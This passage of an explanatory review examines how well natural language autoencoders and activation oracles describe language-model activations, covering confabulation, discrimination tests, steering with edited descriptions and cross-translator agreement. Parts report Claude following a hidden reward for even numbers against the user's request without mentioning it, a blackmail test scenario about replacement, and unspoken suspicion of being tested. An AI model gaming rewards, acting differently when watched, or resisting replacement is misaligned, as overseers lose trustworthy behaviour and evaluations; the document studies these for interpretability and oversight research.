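The correlation between this index and FVE was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. Any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated, so these figures don't show that better reconstruction causes confabulation. The index also depends heavily on writing quality. Late in training, the number of writing defects had roughly doubled, while the share of false claims rose much less.

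The descriptions became more specific during training, but the benefit of reading the right one was smaller than the separation suggests. Separation is the reader's advantage from having the matching description instead of a similar text's, and most of its growth came from the similar text's description becoming more misleading. Without any description, the reader was at chance between two answers. A matching description raised the typical probability of the right answer from 50% to between 60% and 67% after the warm start, and to between 68% and 82% later in training.

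The judge did not assess claims about the model's hidden processing or predictions about later text. All the percentages for false claims in these experiments come from comparing claims with the input, so a claim the input doesn't support could still be true of the activation, as with the supposedly Russian user.

### Telling activations apart without telling truth from falsehood

Denamganaï distinguishes identification from discrimination. A description identifies an activation if it shows which of several activations it belongs to. It discriminates if it lets a monitor tell a true account of that activation from a false one. In training, the reconstructor rebuilds one activation from one description, and the description does not have to rule out a rival account. Denamganaï therefore predicted that NLA descriptions would identify well and discriminate poorly.

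The test used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and 40 conversations between people and chatbots. The reconstructor judged the candidate descriptions by turning each into a vector and choosing the one whose vector was closer to the real activation. It has advantages over a human monitor because it was trained alongside the verbalizer and its output is compared with the real activation.

One part of the test compared the original description with eight descriptions of other conversations, and the original won all 320 comparisons. The other part compared it with altered versions of itself. To make each version, a separate copy of Qwen changed one claim and left at least 96% of the tokens unchanged. For example, where one description said that the user was asking about trademark compliance, the altered version said copyright compliance. Another model checked that each change affected the meaning,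 and Denamganaï used only the versions that passed.

| Rival description | How often the original won |
|---|---|
| Description of another conversation | 100% |
| Same description with one claim changed | 60.2% |
| Same description with one word replaced mechanically | 48.0–50.9% |

The result for changed claims comes from 35 conversations, and its 95% interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, so it is compatible with guessing. Changing two or four claims gave results between 56% and 64%, which is not a clear improvement. There may still be a weak signal, because the original did better against changed claims than against mechanical replacements.

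The geometry explains why one claim matters so little. The vector rebuilt from the original description was already about 22 degrees away from the real activation. Changing one token moved the rebuilt vector by only 1.6 degrees, and almost at right angles to the existing error. For angles this small, Pythagoras' theorem gives a good estimate of the new error:

√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

The error therefore grows by about 0.06 degrees, as Denamganaï also measured for false rivals. Switching to a description of another conversation increased it by almost 24 degrees. Even a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, far more than a false claim did.

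Denamganaï treated the original description as true, which weakens the result. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of the claims in a released NLA's descriptions for the same model were unsupported or contradicted. If many of the changed claims were already false, the test often compared two false claims, and there was no reason to expect the reconstructor to favour the original. The 60.2% figure could then understate how well the reconstructor distinguishes true claims from false ones. A fairer test would start from claims that the conversation confirms.

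The rival descriptions in Denamganaï's experiment also differ only in claims about the conversation, which a monitor could check by reading it. An NLA may be better or worse at distinguishing between claims about the model's intentions, but this experiment provides no evidence either way.

### Information that leaves the average unchanged

A description can also rule out alternatives without improving the reconstruction score. In the earlier example with four equally likely activations, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the description "horizontal" rules out two of them but leaves the average error at 2.

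Lek and colleagues show that this is a general property of the score. Let μ be the average of all the activations that fit a description. If the activations and the reconstructor's guess all have length 1, the smallest possible average error is

2 − 2‖μ‖

The error depends only on the length of that average. The four activations average to (0, 0), and so do the two horizontal ones, so narrowing the four to those two leaves the error at 2. The description "points right or up" leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1), which average to (0.5, 0.5). This average has length 0.71, so the error falls to 2 − 1.41 = 0.59. Both descriptions rule out half the possibilities and so are equally informative (log 2), but only the second lowers the error.

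To reward both, Lek and colleagues developed Flow-NLA. Its reconstructor receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and must remove the noise. Diffusion models, which generate images, learn in a similar way.

Suppose the true activation is (1, 0), and noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 in each coordinate has changed it to (0.55, 0.50). A candidate at distance d from the noisy copy has a probability proportional to exp(−d² / (2 × 0.6²)):

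| Candidate | d² | Probability without a description | Probability given "horizontal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.45 | 0.507 | 0.955 |
| (0, 1) | 0.55 | 0.441 | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | 2.65 | 0.024 | 0.045 |
| (0, −1) | 2.55 | 0.027 | 0 |

The best guess is the average of the candidates, weighted by probability. Without a description, that average is (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. Given "horizontal", it is (0.91, 0), with a squared error of 0.008. The noisy copy makes (−1, 0) unlikely and the description rules out (0, 1), so together they nearly determine the answer.

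If the noisy copy contains almost no noise, the reconstructor can read the answer from it and the description adds nothing, while if the copy is pure noise, the reconstructor can again only guess the average. Flow-NLA therefore adds up the errors over a wide range of noise levels. In the four-direction example, "horizontal" improves the resulting reward by about log 2 on average, which equals its informativeness.

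Lek and colleagues trained Flow-NLAs for the same three models and compared them with the NLAs they had retrained by the original method. Each cell gives the original method first and Flow-NLA second:

| Model | Questions about the text | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.7% → 80.3% | 83.7% → 71.9% | 1.63 → 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2% → 83.8% | 77.8% → 60.8% | 1.38 → 0.89 |
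| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 77.5% → 78.4% | 81.3% → 72.8% | 1.50 → 0.75 |

The Flow-NLAs were about as useful for answering questions and made fewer false claims, but most of their claims still had no support in the text. Predictions of the model's behaviour improved slightly for Gemma and got slightly worse for the other two models. Flow-NLA mostly kept confabulation from rising above its warm-start level and did little to reduce it.

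It is also unclear why Flow-NLA helps. The four-direction example shows why it rewards more kinds of information, but false wording can carry information too. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward may still favour unsupported claims. They also made other changes to the training, such as scoring descriptions with a running average of recent reconstructors, so the new reward may not account for all of the improvement.

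### Rewarding details that appear in the text

A more direct fix is to reward accuracy as well as reconstruction. The researcher who had swapped the names in descriptions for Qwen3.6-27B added a fact-checking score to the training reward. A program finds the names, numbers and other specific details in a description and calculates the share that appear in the source text. If a description mentions Jake and the number 17 but only Jake is in the text, it scores 0.5.

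Over 800 further training steps, the average fact-checking score rose from 0.124 to 0.417. FVE hardly changed (0.413 to 0.419), so reconstruction of that quality did not require false details. Ten language-model judges preferred the descriptions from the new training 83.6% of the time. When the same judges had compared descriptions from before and after ordinary reinforcement learning, they preferred the later ones only 54.5% of the time, which was not clearly different from chance.

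The fact-checking score counts only exact matches, so a verbalizer could score well by using real names in false sentences. The score would also penalise some of the most valuable translations. When a model works out the capital of the state that contains Dallas, its activations may encode Texas, but a program that searches the question for "Texas" won't find it. The reward could encourage the verbalizer to recover the input text rather than report what the model inferred from it. The experiment covered one model and did not test for this.

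Other repairs have been less successful. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto rewarded the verbalizer for sentences that the reconstruction depended on. Two training methods raised this reward, but the one-claim test showed no improvement. The verbalizer had learned to merge and rearrange sentences, which changed how the reward counted them. Dingeto also generated five descriptions of each activation and had a judge choose the most accurate one. This only reduced the share of false claims from 74.7% to 68.8%, because accurate descriptions were rare among the five.

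Denamganaï proposes adding false rival accounts to the training and rewarding the verbalizer for descriptions that favour the true account. Nobody has yet reported results from such training. It would need reliable labels for which account is true, and these are easiest to get for claims about the input.

### Identifying a state is not explaining it

A description may make only correct claims about the input and still be wrong about what the activation does. Šekrst and Geld divide descriptions into identifying clauses, which indicate which state the model is in, and characterising clauses, which describe what that state does. They argue that a reconstruction score can support only the identifying clauses.

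An earlier experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5 illustrates this. The model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers replaced its internal feature for Texas with one for California, it answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This intervention tested what the feature did, because the answer could have stayed "Austin".

Two descriptions of the same internal state of the model, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State", both refer to Texas. Suppose for simplicity that the reconstructor recovers only Texas from either phrase, so both get the same score. A reader can learn how the model got from Dallas to Austin only from the first. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that the two phrases would not give identical vectors in practice, but they argue that any difference in score would reflect how close each vector is to the original, not which phrase explains more.

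Anthropic uses accurate reconstruction as its standard for a good description. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede most of the argument against this standard in their caveats, and they checked their case study findings with other methods.

The remaining disagreement is whether such checks are available when they matter most. Šekrst and Geld argue that they are missing for hidden goals, strategic deception and the belief that a situation is a test, because nobody knows what a model in real use believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did test their measure of this last belief by making prompts more realistic, and found that NLA descriptions then mentioned testing less often. Šekrst and Geld reply that this shows only that some internal state differs between tests and real use. That state might represent artificial wording or the usual format of a benchmark, and it would respond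 to the same changes.

This is a fair objection to taking the words "the model believes it is being tested" literally. It also applies to the coding tests in which translations suggested that Claude suspected a test. But a developer may not need to settle whether the state is a belief, because if changing it makes Claude behave worse, the test results are unreliable either way. The objection is most serious when nobody changes the state and a description is the only evidence.

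Šekrst and Geld propose reporting identifying clauses separately from characterising clauses, and treating the rate of false claims about the input as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims about processing. That estimate may be wrong in either direction, since nobody has shown that the two rates are related. To test a characterising clause, they suggest editing it and rebuilding the activation from both versions of the description. If the two vectors are the same, the score provides no support for the clause. If they differ, researchers can add the difference to the model's activation and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the clause implies.

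## Editing a description to change what the model does

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already used this procedure on the couplet about the carrot. The description of the activation at the line break suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end the next line with "rabbit". If so, replacing the rabbit in the description with another animal should yield a vector that changes the rhyme. An interchange intervention copies a value from a second prompt, but here the researchers only had to edit the description. They changed everything connected with the rabbit rhyme, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They then rebuilt vectors from both versions and added the scaled difference to the model's activation at the line break.

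With R for the reconstructor and h for the activation, the formulas are

Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength. At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation.

Using the difference between the two reconstructions preserves information in h that the reconstructor misses. In an invented example, h is (2, 1, 2), with length 3, and the reconstructor always outputs 0 for the third entry. It turns the original description into (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the edited one into (0.6, 0.8, 0). Δ is then (−0.2, 0.2, 0), and with α = 0.5 the new activation is about (0.94, 2.06, 2), which keeps the third entry. Replacing the activation with the edited description's vector, scaled to length 3, would give (1.8, 2.4, 0) and lose the third entry.

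At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often, and one new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The researchers put the success rate at roughly 50%. Some lines were incoherent, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Direct replacement did not change the rhyme on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the model's rhyme planning. The plan in Opus may therefore act mainly at another layer or be spread over several tokens.

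The rhyme experiment shows that the edit can change the output, but it is weak evidence that the original description was right. The edited text contains the word "mouse", so the added vector may make "mouse" more likely in any context. Neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it", which suggests that the vector overrode the rhyme instead of giving the model a new plan for completing it. The edit might have worked even if the description was false. For example, if the model had planned to end on "habit", subtracting "rabbit" would have done little, but adding "mouse" could still have made the model write "mouse". Deleting the rabbit from the description without adding another animal would be a better test of the original claim.

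### From reward to penalty

The second experiment avoids part of this problem. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) contained a line of code that gave a reward of 0.2 for even numbers. Without that line, Claude always gave an odd number. With it, Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The descriptions indicated that Claude represented even numbers as earning a reward, suspected an alignment test, and was considering both odd and even answers.

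The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of the activation at a single token, the bracket that closes the code. They averaged the difference vectors from five descriptions, added the average at that token only, and repeated the process ten times with new descriptions. Claude still answered with a number every time, but it became much more likely to give an odd one. Random vectors had less effect, so the change did not come merely from disturbing the activation.

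This is stronger evidence than the mouse example because the edit did not introduce the word "odd" or any odd number. To produce an odd answer, later processing had to combine the penalty with the information that it applied to even numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description had captured Claude's belief about its situation, which comes before its choice of a number.

However, the user had also asked for an odd number, and Claude gives one when the prompt offers no reward. A vector that erased the reward, or made Claude more obedient to the user, would have produced the same answers. Random vectors cannot rule this out, because few of them would have either effect. Researchers could add the same vector to a prompt that rewards odd numbers while the user asks for an even one. The answers should become even if the vector turns the reward into a penalty, and stay odd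 if it only favours odd numbers. Erasing the reward would also make the answers even, so a third prompt should leave the choice of number to Claude.

The result is also fragile. Whether Claude answers with an even number depends on small details of the prompt, the size of the reward, and even numerical details of how the computer runs the model. The researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface, apparently because that interface uses different sampling settings.

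### Reading an activation or writing one

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, tested edited descriptions on a different model, Qwen3-1.7B, with many more examples. This small open model writes out its reasoning before it answers and often stops to check its work, starting a paragraph with a word such as "Wait". Vitenko trained an NLA on the model and used it to describe activations at paragraph breaks. The descriptions had some predictive value, since 43.6% of them contained "Wait" before a paragraph that began with that word, compared with 1.7% before an ordinary paragraph.

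Vitenko then replaced the last part of each description, which predicts the coming text, with one of two fixed passages. One predicted a doubt ("Wait, let me double-check that"), and the other predicted that the solution would continue. The table gives the share of next paragraphs that started with a doubt, after a single intervention at α = 0.25:

| Vector added | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before "Wait" |
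|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit predicting doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit predicting continuation | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random, same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Both edits worked in the intended direction where there was room for a change, even though the NLA was poor at rebuilding activations from reasoning (FVE of only 0.30). The random vectors had little effect. The doubt edit has the same weakness as the mouse example, because it contains "Wait" and Vitenko counted doubts by looking for such words. The edit predicting continuation is more convincing, since it reduced doubt without mentioning it.

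The wording of an edit also affects the result. Five paraphrases of the continuation passage gave directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.754, or an angle of about 41 degrees. When Vitenko averaged the doubt edit over 35 points in one solution and applied the average to other problems, it did not reliably add doubts. All 35 points came just before the model expressed doubt anyway, so the edit may have had little to add. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that a description is false.

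Vitenko also points out that the study lacked a control in which the reconstructor receives hand-written passages about checking and continuing, not descriptions of a real activation. If these passages worked equally well, the verbalizer would have contributed nothing to the effect. The experiment would then show that the reconstructor can produce a useful vector from English, but it would not show that the verbalizer can interpret a vector.

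Šekrst and Geld raise a similar doubt about the reward experiment. The difference vector carries the content of the edit, so Claude may respond as if the prompt had a new line announcing a penalty for even numbers. On this reading, the edit does change a state that affects Claude's choice, but that state could be a belief, a representation of the task instructions, or a disposition towards a certain output. The belief and the representation of the instructions are hard to separate here, because the prompt was Claude's only source of information about the reward. The distinction matters more when nobody has told the model the fact it supposedly believes.

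### An unspoken belief about testing

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether Claude will blackmail an engineer named Kyle. In the simulation, Claude learns that Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, Claude declined to blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but a description of one of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

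Nobody can observe whether Claude believed it was in a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect this belief and checked the descriptions. In the earlier experiments, they had edited the descriptions and watched Claude's behaviour. This time, the researchers described the activations at 50 random tokens in each of Claude's responses and had a language model look for signs that Claude thought it was in a test. They flagged a transcript if any of its 50 descriptions contained such a sign.

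They first compared real use with 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capability. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude to write code, they flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations. They treated this 4% as an approximate noise floor. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 Claude never mentioned a test.

Next they steered Claude with vectors taken from the difference between a prompt that announced a test and a matched prompt that did not. Adding the vectors raised the rate of flagged transcripts on all six evaluations, and subtracting them lowered it. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several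 differences were within noise.

The direction of these results is more trustworthy than the percentages. With two flags in 50 transcripts, the 95% interval for the noise floor runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so a rate just above 5% may not be a real difference. The rule of one sign in 50 also turns rare signs into large percentages. If each description independently had a 0.6% chance of containing a sign, the share of flagged transcripts would be

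1 − (1 − 0.006)⁵⁰ ≈ 26%

Anthropic reports this rate for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Its researchers call the rule arbitrary and use the measure only for comparisons. The measure can also miss awareness that Claude states openly. On the blackmail test, Claude wrote about being in a test more often than the descriptions indicated it, and even the descriptions of tokens next to such a statement did not mention it.

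### Belief or artificial-looking prompts

Šekrst and Geld object that the state may represent artificiality instead of a belief, and their objection applies to all three changes. Tests look more artificial than real requests, the rewriting made them look less artificial, and a prompt that announces a test may produce a vector that also represents artificiality. Some of the signs the researchers counted fit this reading too. On SWE-bench, they counted the phrase "Consistent with swebench task format", which describes a format and doesn't show whether Claude thought it was being tested.

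*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) shows how easily format can be mistaken for evaluation awareness. Devbunova trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chat, then rewrote real users' requests in benchmark format. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests, but none of the conversational test prompts. When the training data included tests and ordinary requests in both formats, the error on rewritten requests fell to 7.2%, and the probe recognised all the conversational tests. This suggests that the model also represents something besides format. But those conversational tests were opening lines from a single dialogue dataset, so the second probe may have learned to recognise the dataset.

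The steering results depend on what the added vectors represent. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) built such vectors for ten open models, using 36 combinations of wording around identical tasks. Vectors from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Vectors from different wordings had a similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees, although all were supposed to represent the same concept. Vectors for different concepts can also have similar effects. According to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), adding features related to sycophancy raised one model's evaluation awareness about as much as adding features related to scheming. If the verbalizer read activations that still contained the added vector, it may also have described the vector itself, much as the activation oracle described the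 "pirate" vector.

The best reply is that no single surface feature easily explains all the results. Steering changed the descriptions while the prompt stayed the same. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also examined real conversations that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or attempts to get round Claude's safeguards. These resemble alignment tests in subject, but the rate was low there too. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in six open models, a probe built from simple pairs of prompts also worked on unfamiliar benchmarks and gave some control over behaviour. These results make a narrow format detector less likely, but a broad representation of artificiality would also fit them.

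To separate the two readings, researchers would have to vary the look of a prompt independently of the model's reasons for thinking it is a test:

| Prompt | Prediction if the state is a belief about testing | Prediction if it represents artificiality |
|---|---|---|
| Looks artificial, but the model has good reason to think it real | Few signs of awareness | Many signs |
| Looks natural, but the model has good reason to think it a test | Many signs | Few signs |

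A plain statement in the system prompt might supply the reason. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add a marker to its answer when it recognises an evaluation. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated cut the marker's rate to under 1%. But a verbalizer could pass this test by repeating the statement, so researchers would need to look at behaviour too.

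Researchers could edit "this is a test" to "this is a real request" in the descriptions and add the resulting vector in two situations. In one, the model has learned that the testers favour caution, and in the other that they favour bold action. If the model behaves well for the testers' benefit, the edit should make it less cautious in the first situation and less bold in the second. An edit that works as a fixed instruction, or that only makes the prompt seem natural, should have about the same effect in both. Researchers could also run hand-written passages through the reconstructor to test whether the effect depends on the descriptions. A model whose behaviour doesn't depend on what testers favour would show no difference between the situations, so this experiment could support the belief reading more easily than refute it.

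### What an edit adds to a prediction

A description can predict behaviour without naming its cause if it names something that usually accompanies the cause, as "Python code" did for the neuron that fired on indented text. An intervention can expose this error if changing the named thing doesn't change the behaviour. Interventions also provide evidence about what the model would do under different conditions, which descriptions may not reveal.

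In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) distinguish facts about a text from facts about what a model would have done if the text had been different. They gave Qwen3-8B a prompt containing 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark and ran it again to see whether the answer changed. A judge had to work out from the NLA's description alone whether the mark had caused the mistake. Scores on this task stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and better NLA designs did not raise them. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that several methods of reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether changing a prompt would change a model's behaviour.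 The activation may contain little information about such alternatives, in which case researchers have to make the change and observe the result.

An edit tests only the claim that it changes. If the reconstructor simply added up one vector for each claim, the difference for the couplet would be

[R(mouse) + R(white jacket)] − [R(rabbit) + R(white jacket)] = R(mouse) − R(rabbit)

The researchers left the invented white jacket in both versions of the description, so it cancels out, and the model would write about a mouse with or without it. A real reconstructor is more complicated, and the cancellation is only approximate. One of Vitenko's descriptions likewise quoted a sentence that the model had never written, and that sentence stayed in place while the edit changed the prediction after it.

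The scaling in the formula also makes it hard to tell how much an edited claim matters in ordinary use. In Denamganaï's experiment, changing one token of a description turned the rebuilt vector by 1.6 degrees, so the difference was about 2.8% as long as the vector. Steering with that difference at α = 0.5 would enlarge it about 18 times. This lets researchers detect the effect of a claim that barely changes the reconstruction score, but it may also push the activation far outside its normal range. Effects that appear at low strength, as in Vitenko's single edits, are therefore better evidence about what the model normally does.

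## Agreement between translations, translators and readers

Each edit tests only one claim, and most descriptions contain many. It takes less work to translate the same activation several times, or with several translators, and give more weight to the claims that recur. This check is less useful if the translators tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose that two translators try to name a model's secret word. Each is right 60% of the time, and its wrong answers are equally likely to be any of ten words. If their errors are independent:

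- both are right with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36;
- both give the same wrong word with a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.016.

Suppose two translators are each right 60% of the time, their errors are independent, and when both are wrong they give the same translation 10% of the time. They then agree 37.6% of the time, and when they agree, they are right about 96% of the time (0.36 / 0.376). If they instead share all their errors, they always agree but are still right only 60% of the time.

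Partial sharing removes most of the benefit. If the translators take their answer from a common source half the time and work independently otherwise, the chance that an agreed answer is right is

(0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.36) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.376) ≈ 70%

Agreement is also weaker evidence that a translation is correct when there are few possible answers. If two independent translators are each right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, they are right in 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%, of the cases where they agree.

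### What translators have in common

Most translators of activations share at least one of three things:

- **The base model.** An NLA's verbalizer and reconstructor both start as copies of the target, and activation oracles are usually fine-tuned copies of it too.
- **The warm-start text.** Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries for Anthropic's NLAs, so they may all have learned its guesses about what a language model represents.
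- **The training data.** Activation oracles, Chalnev's NLA and the question-answering version of Anthropic's verbalizer all learned from the LatentQA questions.

In the PersonaQA tests, a verbalizer guessed people's attributes from the cultural associations of their names. A second verbalizer built on the same model would probably make many of the same guesses, so agreement between the two would not be evidence about the target.

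Choosing models from different companies only partly prevents shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Pairs from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models, whoever made them. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong.

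If the two translators in the example also gave the same answer in 60% of the cases where both were wrong, an agreed answer would be right 79% of the time (0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16 × 0.6)). Even this figure assumes that their errors are independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some of that correlation may come from events nobody could have foreseen.

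Majority votes have the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

Shared errors can also distort the grading of translations. Kim and colleagues found that a language model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks wrong answers as correct when it would have given them too. This matters less when the judge can check a claim against the source text, as the graders of NLA descriptions could, than when it has to rely on its own knowledge.

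### Claims that recur across tokens

Researchers can look for agreement within one translator by comparing its descriptions of the activations at several neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier descriptions repeated each claim about the final token. Claims that recurred more often were more likely to be true.

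An invented detail may well change from one description to the next, because the verbalizer receives a different activation at each token and its wording is partly random. But the detail may also recur, because the activations all come from nearly the same text and the verbalizer has the same biases each time. If it tends to mention a famous king whenever a text is about Korean history, the king may appear in several descriptions without being in the text. The test also covered only claims about the input, so it doesn't show whether recurring claims about the model's reasoning are more reliable.

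A claim's recurrence is more informative when compared with how often rival claims recur. To study why Claude answered English messages in other languages, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched the descriptions of five transcripts for the names of languages. Claude had switched to a different language in each transcript (Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish). The language it eventually used appeared in the descriptions persistently and well before the reply, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. A verbalizer with a general tendency to mention foreign languages would have raised both counts.

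True claims may also appear in few descriptions. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* covers twelve fine-tuned models, each hiding the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The descriptions named the secret word at only 14% to 27% of token positions. If each position had an independent 27% chance, a rule that kept only claims found in at least five of ten descriptions would keep the secret word about one time in ten. A better test would compare how often "ship" appears in descriptions for the model that hides it and for the models that hide other words.

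### Twenty answers to the same question

Another option is to ask an activation oracle the same question repeatedly about the same activations. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested this on models that had learned to hint at a secret word without using it. The oracle never saw the target model's text, and its prompt was the same for all 20 possible words, so without the activations it could be right at most one time in twenty.

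The researchers sampled 20 answers and used the share of the most common one as a measure of confidence. If 15 of the 20 answers were "blue", the confidence in "blue" was 75%. A confidence measure is well calibrated if answers with 75% confidence are right 75% of the time. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and AUROC measures how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. These are the ranges over oracles for four models, with 6,000 questions for each:

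| Source of the confidence | Right answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement over 20 answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| A number that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Choice from a list of the 20 words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

For answers in free text, agreement was the most reliable measure across the four oracles. The confidence an oracle stated in writing was useless. In one case, an oracle stated 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one, while agreement was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

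How often an oracle's answers agree depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how much the answers vary, so the agreement rate can't be read directly as the probability that an answer is right. At a temperature of 0.3, the oracle for Qwen3.6-27B mostly repeated itself, but its answers were right 23% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.48. Torrielli and colleagues therefore chose the temperature at which average agreement matched accuracy on a few known words. Five words were enough, but the best temperature ranged from 1.0 to 2.0 depending on the oracle.

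Twenty answers from one oracle, unlike answers from twenty translators, also only estimate how likely that oracle is to give an answer, so a mistake it usually makes will get high agreement. Most of the wrong answers named none of the 20 candidates and were words such as "secret" or "password", often taken from the question. When none of an oracle's 20 answers contained the right word, choosing from the list of candidates still found it about one time in four, five times the rate expected from guessing. The activations and the oracle could therefore supply the answer even when all 20 samples missed it, though an auditor looking for an unknown goal would have no list to choose from.

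The task may also make agreement look like a more reliable sign of correctness than it generally is, because the target's text never contains the secret word. Where the text suggests a plausible but wrong answer, an oracle might give that answer consistently.

### Other methods and other random seeds

Two methods that work differently should share fewer errors than two similar ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared NLA descriptions with the features of a sparse autoencoder (the entries in its learned dictionary). They found strong agreement overall but had trouble measuring it, because the descriptions are more specific than the features. A feature for Korean history, for example, would support a description's theme but couldn't confirm that the text mentions a particular king. The comparison is therefore least useful for checking specific details, which NLAs get wrong most often.

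It is also easy to count the same evidence twice. In the case where Claude reported 491 instead of the tool's 492, the attribution graphs that supported the NLA's explanation were built from sparse autoencoder features, so agreement with both the graphs and the features would not be two independent confirmations.

Sparse autoencoders don't always agree with one another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained them on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting values. They paired each feature from one run with a feature from the other to maximize average similarity, once using the vectors that detect the features and once using the vectors that rebuild the activation from them. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine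 similarity of at least 0.7.

For Llama 3 8B, runs with about 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. For the much smaller Pythia-160M, runs shared 42%, and about 35% of a run's features had no match in any of eight other runs. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. An older design that penalises the total strength of the active features was more stable than the newer one, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features.

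A feature that appears in only one run may still be real. One such feature detected abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 on the detection test. Its closest match in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. Features found in more runs had better labels on average, but many found in only one run also had good labels. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

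If a second dictionary lacks a feature, that is weak evidence against a translation that mentions it. A match between seeds is also limited evidence for that translation, because both runs used the same data and training objective and could have learned the same artefact. For NLAs, changing the warm-start text would be a harder test than changing the seed, since an NLA trained on false summaries scored almost as well as an ordinary one.

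### Whether another reader gets the same meaning

The reconstructor also has to interpret descriptions the way human readers do. If it has learned a private code, it can rebuild the activation accurately from a description whose ordinary meaning is false.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by rewriting descriptions and measuring the fall in FVE. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them and translating them into French caused only small drops, which did not grow during training. These changes should have broken a code that depended on the order of the points or the choice of English words. Removing contradictory claims caused a large drop, as did cutting the description to two or three sentences. Both rewrites remove information, so the researchers don't count these drops as clear evidence of a code. Still, contradictory claims can't all be true, so the first drop fits the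 earlier finding that false claims can help the reconstructor.

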